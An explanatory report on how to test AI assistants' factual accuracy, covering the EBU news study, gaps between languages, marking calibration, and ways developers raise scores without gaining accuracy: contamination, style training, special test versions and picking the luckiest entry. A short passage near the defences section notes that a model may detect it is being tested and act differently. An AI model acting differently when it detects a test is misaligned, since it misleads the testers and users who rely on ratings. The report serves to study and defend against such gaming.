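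Results depended more on the question than on the assistant. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC could also compare its results with those of its earlier test, which used answers collected in December 2024. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop too large to be luck. But the share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. ChatGPT's lack of progress is not surprising, since it ran on GPT-4o both times.

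The two rounds also differed in ways that could bias the comparison in either direction. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round, so the switch to free ones may have hidden some of the progress. But the second round's questions had to be ready further in advance, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants.

### Weaknesses of the study

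Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few users would type and which may have made Gemini look worse. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a wrong or uncheckable claim about its sources, such as "according to CBC News" with no link to CBC. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers, and the EBU suspected that Gemini was responding to the instruction in words only. The instruction is less likely to explain the 42% of Gemini's answers that had no direct link to any source.

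Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from their websites, but they lifted the blocks while collecting the answers, which also made the test easier. Ordinary users may therefore get answers based on poorer sources than the answers in the study were.

A more serious weakness is that each broadcaster marked only its own set of answers, so the study can't show whether an error rated "significant" in Lisbon would have been rated minor in Oslo. The central team supplied definitions, examples and training videos, and project staff checked every significant issue that the journalists reported. These checks would have removed some false alarms, but they were less likely to find errors that the journalists had missed.

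Broadcasters also compete with assistants, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which marked two of the sets, is among the media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. These interests could bias judgements about context or tone, and a journalist who has just seen an assistant misquote a colleague may also be less forgiving on those points. They are no reason to doubt the plainest errors, such as three answers that named Francis as pope after his death.

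The figures are also old. By the time the study came out in October 2025, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o as the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The EBU wanted to repeat the research regularly, but according to Advanced Television, it was still citing the same 45% at its Geneva event in July 2026, so there had probably been no newer round. The time it takes may be one reason, as some journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

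### Differences between broadcasters

One of the broadcasters, Finland's Yle, tested in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of about 120 answers each. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% in the best set to 67% in the worst, and the share with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% to 40%. If the true rate of significant issues were 45% everywhere, chance alone would typically spread 23 sets of this size from about 36% to 54%. Correlation between answers in the same set would widen that range somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the observed range.

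The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages. Scores may differ because assistants are worse at some languages or find fewer sources in them, because some broadcasters' websites are harder to search, or because some teams marked more strictly. When it announced the results, the EBU (2025) nevertheless called the problem systemic and "not tied to language, market or AI assistant". That is true in that every set contained serious errors, but the error rate may well depend on the language, and the study can't show whether it does.

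The existing data could help separate some of these explanations. ARD and ZDF both broadcast in German to Germany, so neither language nor country could explain a large gap between their results. Comparing the two would give a rough idea of how much differences in marking and websites matter, although they collaborated on the study and may have marked more alike than other pairs of broadcasters. However, the EBU published only the highest and lowest figures, without naming the broadcasters.

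The evidence on links is better because software can count them. Assistants were significantly more likely to give at least one direct source when they answered in English. Georgia's public broadcaster found that most answers drew on English-language summaries, even though it had asked for its own site. Ukraine's broadcaster counted more than 40 uses of Wikipedia and noted that the Ukrainian edition often contains errors.

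In one of the study's most striking examples, ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Donald Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. The EBU presents this difference as a possible effect of the user's language or location, but it could also have come from using two different assistants or from instructing each to use the local broadcaster's reporting.

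### Translated questions and local facts

Translation can change a question's meaning. One of the shared questions was "Is climate change getting better?", but the German version that ARD used appears in the study as "Can climate change be stopped?" The first is about a trend and the second is about what is still possible, so a correct answer to one could be a poor answer to the other.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes similar difficulties in a project by government AI institutes. English names left in translated prompts produced a mixture of languages. Machine translations into Cantonese needed heavy correction because the software confused it with Mandarin. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, but warn that even adapted prompts are hard to make equivalent.

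Even a perfectly translated question may be one that local users would never ask. A Finnish version of the question about Eastmere's parking permits would test whether an assistant can read Finnish and find a fact about a British town, but a Finn is more likely to want the price of parking in Tampere. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) makes this argument about Russian. Its developers wrote Russian fact tests because translated English ones miss the history, geography and culture that matter most to local users.

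The right answer can also depend on the country. One prompt in the institutes' project tested whether a model would help somebody infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so the request was harmless there. The team was marking Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so it could not have worked out which law applied from the language alone. A reference answer therefore needs to specify the country it applies to, as well as the date.

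Testers can label in advance the questions whose correct answer depends on the region. *XLQA* (2025) extends 3,000 questions to eight languages and labels them this way. Without such labels, a grader might fail an assistant for giving a Swiss user the Swiss rule.

Local writers can avoid most of these problems, but they can't guarantee that their questions are as hard as those written elsewhere. The broadcasters' shared questions made comparison easier but left out most local news, because the project team favoured stories that as many broadcasters as possible had covered. When Norway's broadcaster added its own question about the Frosta case, one of the country's biggest recent stories, Copilot refused to answer. A good test needs some shared questions to compare performance across languages, and some local ones to show how well models serve users in each country.

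### How large are the gaps between languages?

The clearest measurement comes from Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, who separated a model's knowledge of a country from its ability in a language. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions about official population and health statistics, which the team also translated into English. They asked each question about Nigeria, the United States and Britain. Eight models answered all 1,500 combinations from memory. These are the average shares of right answers in English and Yorùbá:

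| Language of the question | About the US | About Britain | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 49% | 20% |
| Yorùbá | 27% | 28% | 11% |

In English, scores were 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the United States. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by 9 points on Nigerian facts and by more than 20 on American and British ones. A test that only translated questions about the United States would therefore have shown the language gap but missed the larger gap in knowledge of Nigeria. A test that asked about Nigeria only in Yorùbá would have combined both gaps in one score.

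Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to answer Yorùbá questions in English, which raised the average on Nigerian facts by only about two points. They conclude that a model that fails a Nigerian question in Yorùbá does not know the fact. That goes too far, because the models still had to understand the question in Yorùbá. All eight models gave the age range of the women interviewed in a 2024 survey when asked in English, but only four did when asked in Yorùbá, so at least for that fact, the other four knew the answer and failed because of the language.

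The averages also hide large differences between models. On Nigerian facts, GPT-5.6 scored 28% in English and 22% in Yorùbá, while Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% to 2%. Small gaps mean little, because there were only 100 questions about Nigeria and the answers to 81 of them came from a single survey report. Claude Opus 5 marked all the models' responses, including its own, and no human checked its marking.

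Accuracy depends even more on the kind of fact. In a separate English test covering all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 answered 98% of questions on politics and 96% on culture correctly, but only 26% on statistics. A tester who asked only about capitals and leaders would conclude that the model is accurate about Africa. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models learn little from figures in the tables of PDF reports, in which case searching those tables would help. Their results therefore don't show how accurate an assistant with web search would be.

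For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages, using local sources such as dictionaries, official sites and regional forums. Each of 21 models answered every question five times. A model's score combines the share of all questions it answered correctly with the share of attempted questions it answered correctly.

| Model | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
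|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.9 | 79.7 | 56.8 | 52.8 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.5 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 34.9 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 42.0 | 16.9 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro (high) | 53.3 | 48.0 | 55.7 | 27.6 | 30.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in English, but Claude scored 33 points lower in Chinese. An English rating would have been a poor guide for a Chinese user choosing between them. Claude's low score may partly reflect caution, since across all languages it gave no definite answer to 39% of questions and had the lowest share of wrong answers of any model. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) also found that models ranked very differently on Korean facts than on English tests.

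The table is better for comparing models in one language than for comparing languages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Thai questions were easier on average and the Japanese ones harder, so a lower Japanese score doesn't prove that a model knows less about Japan. Most languages had only 80 to 95 questions, so the margins of error are around 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first, was also the AI judge. The team also screened draft questions with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and flagged those the models often got right for possible revision or replacement, which may have put related models at a disadvantage.

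Translating the questions into English would not have solved the problem, since it raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5 in one check. Answering in the original language with web search gave 25.9. Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages. Web search raised some models' scores by four or five points and left another's unchanged, so a tester can't assume that turning on search will make an assistant equally good everywhere.

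### What governments have tested together

Official institutes have run three joint tests through a network set up in November 2024 by ten members, including Japan, Kenya, the United States and the European Union. None covered the everyday accuracy of AI assistants. Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, reports that the first used existing tests of mathematics, reading and academic knowledge on one model, Llama 3.1 405B. That first joint test showed that testing in several languages was feasible, but that the institutes needed to agree on their methods.

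Singapore's institute led the second project, the one with the Cantonese prompts, which tested two models in ten languages. The participating institutes had both people and an AI judge mark the answers. The project tested safety, including responses to requests for help with crime, but its findings on marking also matter for accuracy. The judge and the human markers disagreed on less than 5% of answers in four of the languages, but on 10.6% in Mandarin, 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese.

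If an AI judge made errors at similar rates in an accuracy test, a gap in scores between two languages could come entirely from the marking. But disagreement with human markers doesn't by itself show that the judge was wrong. Most languages had few human markers, and some markers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

Some answers did not fit the marking scheme. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's father, one model produced incoherent Telugu about a film star, then switched to English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the project for unusual cases. An accuracy test should record unintelligible answers and answers in the wrong language separately, because they fail the user but may not contain a false claim about the subject.

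The third test, which the UK AI Security Institute helped to run, was about AI agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a general guide for outside testers, recommends using the same criteria, rubrics and markers for every model, and checking automated marks against human ones on a representative sample. The same people can mark every model within one language, but nobody can mark in all 14 of the broadcasters' languages. An AI judge can, but the second joint test suggests that its marks need a separate human check in each language.

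### Putting markers on the same scale

A tester can find out how strict each team is by having every team mark the same "anchor" answers, after a panel has agreed which of them are good. The tester can then use each team's pass rates on the good and bad anchors to correct that team's results, with the formula given earlier for AI judges.

Suppose the panel has agreed that 60 of 100 anchors are good and 40 are bad.

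| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Good anchors passed | 57 of 60 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Bad anchors passed | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Answers passed in the team's own language | 65% | 50% |
| Corrected share of good answers | 60% | 60% |

Team A's corrected share is (65 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20), or 60%. The assistant does equally well in both languages, but before the correction it scores 15 points higher in team A's because team B is stricter. Using only 100 anchors would by itself leave a margin of error of eight or nine points on each corrected figure. Halving that margin would take about 400 anchors.

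The anchors also have to be in a language that every team reads well, which usually means English. People may overlook errors in a foreign language that they would notice in their own, so a correction based on English anchors may not be exactly right for answers in a team's own language. Bilingual markers could test this by marking some answers in both languages. Teams should mark the anchors at intervals among their other answers, without knowing which answers are anchors, so that they don't mark them with extra care.

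Software could reduce human marking. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) comes with tools that flag suspect words in 30 European languages. Its developers trained the tools on artificial errors and report results for only four languages: English, German, Danish and Icelandic. The tools look for inconsistent or unsupported statements, so they can't replace a marker who knows whether a local fact is true. They could still help a small team decide which answers to check first.

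### One result for each language

Testers should publish a separate result for each language and country, because a pooled figure depends on who took part. Four of the broadcasters' 23 sets were in English and only one was in Spanish, although hundreds of millions of people speak Spanish. None was in Arabic or Hindi. If more English-language broadcasters had joined, the overall 45% could have changed even if the assistants had stayed the same.

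Reporting a separate result for each language takes many more questions. With 100 questions per language, each result would have a margin of error of about 9 points. Reducing that to 3.5 points would take 675 questions per language, or 9,450 across 14 languages. A tester with a small budget would do better to cover three or four languages properly and add others later.

Readers could then compare how well assistants work in their own language, which is what they need to know when choosing one. A comparison between languages should use only the shared questions and correct for differences in how strictly markers grade. An assistant's English rating should not appear in its versions for other languages. If nobody has tested the assistant in the user's language, the label should read "not yet tested in this language".

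## How can a developer score well without being more accurate?

The surest way to raise a model's score on an accuracy test is to make the model more accurate, but there are easier ways. The model may have seen the questions before, or the developer may train it for the style of the test. The developer may also correct only the answers that the tester published, enter a version that customers don't get, or enter many versions and publicise the best. Some of this can happen without intent to deceive. The best-documented cases come from a coding test and a popularity ranking, but an accuracy rating would be vulnerable to all of these problems.

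### Questions the model has seen before

Developers train models on web text that may contain a benchmark's questions and answers. A model contaminated in this way can answer the test questions correctly without being any better at similar ones.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. A model has to fix a reported fault, and the original programmer's fix serves as the reference answer. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task and find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the task's wording for at least some tasks. In one case Gemini needed only the task's reference number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required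 a setting with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, and the model recalled the name from the software's release history. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much memorization raised the scores, but it has stopped reporting them.

A model that learned the price of Eastmere's parking permit from a leaked answer sheet can give the correct price in an accuracy test. But the leak makes its score overestimate how accurately it would answer other questions.

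An assistant with web search can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research assistants on six sets of medical questions. For 60 of 100 questions from one set, Gemini Deep Research opened web pages that contained both the question and its answer. Another assistant, Tongyi Deep Research, found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in an older set. It got about 97% of those questions right, compared with 84% of those for which its search found only links to test-related sites. The questions with leaked answers may have been easier, and the assistant would have answered many of them correctly without the leaks. Overall, the researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

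An assistant asked about parking permits should look up the council's price list. If it finds the tester's answer sheet instead, it can score well without being any better at answering residents' questions.

### Training for a familiar style

The other well-documented cases concern Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking now called Arena. Visitors type in a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The operator turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them. The scores reflect which answers people prefer, and those may not be the most accurate ones.

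For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how many of their training examples came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, which has 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. An AI judge compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

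| Training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Right answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

In the experiment by Singh's team, the model's share of wins on ArenaHard more than doubled, while its knowledge did not improve. LMArena, which operates the live ranking, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and no human votes, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much in the live ranking. That objection is correct. Most of Singh's team also worked for Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking. But live prompts repeat too, and 7.3% of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

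Training for a test is harmless when the test resembles ordinary use, as when a carmaker prepares for crashes at every speed, but it becomes a problem when the test is narrow. If every question in an accuracy rating asked for a single number, a developer could train its model to give short numerical answers, which wouldn't help people who wanted the rules explained.

### Correcting only the published questions

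When a tester publishes the questions an assistant failed, the developer can correct those answers but may fix nothing else. In January 2026 a *Guardian* investigation found that Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so people with a liver problem could have thought they were healthy. Google removed the summaries only for specific phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* adds that slightly reworded searches could still produce them.

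The news site Storyboard18 reports that a few hours after the *Guardian* published its story, the reworded searches no longer produced summaries either, though Google still offered to answer the same questions in its separate AI Mode. It is also sensible to remove a dangerous answer immediately and work out a general solution later. But while the fix covered only the original searches, anyone who repeated just those would have thought the problem was solved.

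Suppose an assistant gets 350 of 500 questions right and the tester publishes the 150 it got wrong. If the developer corrects 100 of those answers one by one, the assistant will score 90% when it retakes the test, but still about 70% on new questions.

### A special version for the test

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. In the announcement, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta said the score came from "an experimental chat version", which was not the version it released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second. LMArena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd.

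LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which show that it tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with plenty of emoji. These habits don't fully explain its high rank, because it fell only to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting. The drop to 32nd place was smaller than it sounds, since many models had nearly the same score. But anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a different model from the one that held that rank.

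LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. Months later, Yann LeCun, who was leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports the interview, notes that LeCun had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His account may therefore be second-hand, but it fits what LMArena found.

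Arena's rules are now stricter. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, requires a developer that launches a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Developers may still choose the standing instructions Arena uses to test a model, so its answers can differ from those in the developer's own app.

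### The luckiest of many versions

Singh and colleagues found that in the month before the Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 private models in the main Arena ranking and another 16 in the Arena ranking for image tasks. Developers could see the scores of their private models and release only the one they preferred.

Even if all the versions are equally good, the best score will be too high. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% and the test has 500 questions. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

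√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points

If a developer enters ten versions of a model that are each 70% accurate, and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above 70%. The top-scoring version will therefore look about 3 points more accurate than it is.

| Equally good versions entered | How much too high the best score is, on average |
|---|---|
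| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points |
| 27 | 4.1 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points |

In practice the errors are partly correlated, because an easy set of questions raises every version's score. If the correlation is 0.5, the gain from ten versions falls to 2.2 points. The versions may also differ in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. If their true accuracies typically vary by 2 points as well, the highest-scoring of the ten will look about 4.5 points better than the average version, and about half of that lead will be luck.

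Singh and colleagues tried this in the real ranking by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical models were within the normal margin of error, but a developer that picks the higher score benefits from that error every time.

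The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that this simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions, and calculated a gain of only about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes. LMArena's figure is the better estimate of the gain from luck alone, but it depends on the number of votes. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, the gain would be about 19 points, because chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes. A model with a 19-point lead wins less than 53% of votes, a difference that hardly matters to a user but is enough to pass several models in a crowded ranking.

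LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could enter as many private models as the system could handle. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from university laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew this was allowed.

If a model's score comes from votes cast before its release, Arena now marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This should remove most of the luck, because the new votes play no part in choosing the winner. But developers can still test many private versions and withdraw one before its rating settles. Arena also gives them conversations from these tests to help improve their models, so a company that enters more versions gets more training material.

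### Which defences work

Keeping the questions private is the most useful single defence. It stops developers from training on the questions and from running the test themselves on hundreds of versions of a model. A limit on official entries would not prevent that internal testing. Privacy protects less against training for a style, because a few published examples are enough to reveal the style.

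Many testers keep only some questions private. The recall part of Google's FACTS, for example, has 1,052 public questions and 1,052 private ones. A tester can compare a model's scores on the two halves. When scores are near 70%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points. If one model scores 10 points higher on the public half and its rivals do equally well on both, that model has probably seen the public questions. But the FACTS score that Cheng and colleagues report averages both halves, so a developer could still raise it by training on the public questions. For this reason, a public rating should count only the private half.

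Questions about recent events also protect against contamination, because the answers did not exist when the developer trained the model. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before the test was made. With search switched off, every model got less than 2% right. On BrowseComp, an older test of web search, one model without search had answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four tries. With search switched on, scores were 25 to 40 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and the models' ranking changed. People needed about the same effort for both tests, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the drop. Much of the success on BrowseComp therefore seems to have come from information the models had learned in training.

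Fresh questions take a lot of work to produce and don't stay fresh. At least three people checked each question in *LiveBrowseComp*, and the finished set is now on Hugging Face, a public site where search assistants can find it. *LiveBrowseComp* also leaves out widely reported events and any question that one of three people could solve within half an hour, so its scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. A public rating would need easier questions and some about older facts, since people ask about those too.

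Rewording the questions at random is much cheaper. The tester's software could replace a question about what a resident's parking permit costs in Eastmere with one about how much somebody would pay to park outside their own house there. This would have exposed Google's first correction to the liver searches. Rewording doesn't help if the answer has leaked, because a model that has memorised the £75 can give it in reply to either question. Changing the facts in the question works better, for example by describing a resident who applied before the price went up. Somebody then has to check that each new version still has one right answer and is about as hard as the original.

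The tester can guard against special versions by testing the product that customers get, ideally through an account the developer doesn't recognise. If a developer wants a rating in time for a launch, the tester can publish a provisional one and repeat the test on the released product. The repeat needs new questions because, if the developer chose the version from many for its high score, that score may have been partly luck. New questions also show whether the developer fixed more than the published failures.

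Singh and colleagues propose limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time and publishing every score, including those of versions the developer never releases. The limit would help less than it seems, since a developer could enter three versions in March and three more in April. Publishing every score is the stronger rule, because readers who see that a company's ten entries scored between 67% and 73% won't take the 73% at face value. Developers would object that this reveals unfinished work. A tester can avoid that dispute by examining only released products, but its results then come out some weeks after the launch.

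A model may also detect that it is being tested. This should matter little for factual questions, because detecting the test doesn't supply a fact the model lacks, such as the price of a permit. But the model might search for longer or abstain more often than it would for an ordinary user, so testers should make their questions look like those of ordinary users.

### The cost of secrecy

Even careful testers make mistakes, and outsiders can't find them if the questions are secret. Three experts had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI later took 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly because the marking software rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole test was flawed. Because the tasks were public, anyone with enough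 engineers could have done the same review.

A private accuracy test could contain similar mistakes for years. If the tester's answer sheet still listed the price of an Eastmere permit as £60, every assistant that correctly said £75 would lose a point. The developers might suspect an error, but they couldn't identify it.

Private questions also become less private each time the tester uses them, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can record every question the model receives. Singh and colleagues note that these developers can collect all the prompts that Arena sends them, while a developer whose model runs on somebody else's servers may have to ask Arena for a 20% share. An accuracy tester exposes its questions in the same way whenever it uses an app or an API. The developer would have to pick the test questions out of millions of others, which is easy if they all come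 from one account in the tester's name. It wouldn't get the reference answers, but looking up a few hundred facts takes little work.

### Letting outsiders check a private test

A tester can limit both problems by retiring questions regularly. Suppose it has 1,000 private questions and replaces 250 of them every three months. It publishes the retired ones with their reference answers, the assistants' replies and the marks. If the tester chose the 250 at random and outsiders find that 3% of their reference answers were wrong, the error rate among the remaining questions is probably between 1% and 5%. The tester should also correct the old scores. It can use the 750 questions that stay in use to compare one quarter with the next, though developers may have seen those several times by then.

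Keeping half of the test permanently public lets developers and researchers examine that half from the first day, but it can't show whether the answers in the private half are right. The tester could also add a few questions to the public half about places that don't exist, with invented answers. A model that gives those answers with search switched off has almost certainly trained on the public file.

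For the questions still in use, the tester can show everything to an outside auditor who promises to keep it confidential. The auditor could recheck 100 randomly chosen reference answers and a sample of the marks, and publish the number of errors it finds. This is quicker than waiting until the questions are no longer in use, and a developer that disputes its score could complain to the auditor. But the public has to trust the auditor as well as the tester, and the auditor must not work for any of the developers.

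NewsGuard has given researchers newer false claims and prompts on request, so that they can run their own tests. These tests can show whether chatbots still repeat false claims, but researchers can't use the new prompts to check how NewsGuard marked the old answers.

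## On what terms do testers reach the models?

Anyone can test an AI assistant by opening an account and asking it questions. A tester who wants more access can pay to query the underlying model through its API, try a new model before its release under an agreement with the developer, or examine the developer's internal versions and records. Testers can use this deeper access to answer questions that they can't answer with an ordinary account, but it also gives the developer more control over the test.

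| Arrangement | What it can show about accuracy | Main cost | How the developer could influence the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product, used anonymously | How often the product people use gives wrong answers to the test questions | Staff time | Correcting only the published failures, or closing the account |
| Paid API | How accurate a named model is under fixed settings | Usage fees, plus a check against the app | Recognising the tester's account and recording its questions |
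| Early access under an agreement | How accurate the next version is likely to be | Negotiation, security and tight deadlines | Choosing the tester, the version and the time allowed |
| Access to logs or internal versions | How often real users get wrong answers, and why | Vetting, and staff on site | Limiting what the tester sees or publishes |

### The app and the API

Testing the app anonymously comes closest to what users experience and guards against companies giving testers a special version, but it takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a tester puts 500 questions to four assistants and needs three minutes to paste in each question and save the answer with its sources. One round takes 100 hours before anyone marks an answer, so a weekly test would occupy nearly three full-time employees.

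Software can do the same round overnight through the APIs. If each answer costs 5p, the round costs £100. The tester can also fix the settings and often choose a dated version of the model that won't change during the test. But this tests the model without the product built around it.

Even a missing date can change an answer. Developers' standing instructions for their apps usually include the current date. If somebody asks in June 2026 what a parking permit costs in Eastmere "now", a model without the date or a search tool could treat the end of its training data as the present and answer £60. If the question doesn't name the town, the app may be able to use the customer's location, but an API request usually doesn't include it. Safeguards can differ too, as in the dispute over Claude's answers about voting.

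A tester can copy some of the app's features. Anthropic, for example, has published the instructions it gives Claude in its own apps, so a tester could add them to each API request. The app's search system and its rules for sending easy questions to a smaller model are harder to reproduce. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends reaching a system the way its end users do, "such as via API". Testing via API suits software that a business has built on an API, but most ChatGPT and Gemini users type into the app.

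The tester can find out how much the difference matters by putting the same questions through both. Suppose exactly one of the two gives a right answer on 15% of questions. The formula given earlier for comparing two models then shows that about 110 questions would detect a ten-point gap in accuracy 80% of the time, while a five-point gap would take about 460. Running the 110-question check by hand for four assistants would take 22 hours. If it found no clear gap, the tester could reasonably use the API for its weekly tests and repeat the check every few months.

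### What the tester has to record

A report should state the product, version, date, settings and the company running the model, because a change in any of them can change the result. Several companies may offer the same freely downloadable model, and its abilities can differ materially between them, according to guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One provider may limit how much text the model can take in, and another may store the model's internal numbers less precisely to save money. Faults in a provider's software can also weaken a model without anyone noticing. The Network suggests running a small trial first to check whether the scores roughly match those the developer has published.

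It also advises testers to save every question and answer, along with the provider, the exact prompts, the amount of reasoning the model was set to do, and whether its safeguards were on. Testers need the saved answers as well as the settings because a model can answer the same question differently even with random word choice turned off.

Apps show less of this information. A tester can still note the time, country, subscription level and chosen mode, and save a screenshot that shows whether the assistant searched the web. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), adds that testers should explain which kind of use a test represents. An expert who writes careful prompts on a paid account may get better answers than someone using the free version on a phone.

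### Access before release

With early access, a tester could publish a rating on launch day, and the developer could correct serious errors before the public saw them. But the tester may get very little time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of developers demanding "razor-thin" turnaround times and limiting access to details of their models. Any rating would also be provisional until the tester repeated the test on the released product.

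Government institutes have made such arrangements for safety testing. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models with developers' cooperation. Continued access after release would also help accuracy testers, who could compare the early version with the one customers got. However, these arrangements are voluntary and cover dangerous capabilities and safety, so they give outside accuracy testers no right to the same access.

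A newer American programme comes closer to an accuracy test. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes how developers can volunteer models for testing on hidden data, with public results. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Other organisations can supply data for their own tasks, so a benefits agency could perhaps contribute benefits questions if the programme expands to cover them.

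The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in its account of third-party assessment that outsiders may check a developer's tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. An independent accuracy rating would most resemble the second of these. The Forum says that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and that developers may involve them at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

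Those conditions are understandable for testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, but in a public accuracy rating they would let each company decide when and how outsiders examined its models. The Forum represents developers and explicitly excludes general performance tests from its account, so its members have not promised to accept an accuracy rating on these or any other terms.

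### Inside the company

The most valuable thing a developer has for an accuracy tester is its record of what people ask. A random sample of 1,000 factual questions from that record would give a fairly precise error rate. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. Testers could also use internal records to check whether a wrong answer began with a bad search and whether the test questions had been in the training data.

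The questions may contain private medical or financial details, so the tester might have to do the marking on the developer's computers and take away only the totals. The developer would then have to let the tester choose the sample, or the tester would be doing what one survey respondent, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, called "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

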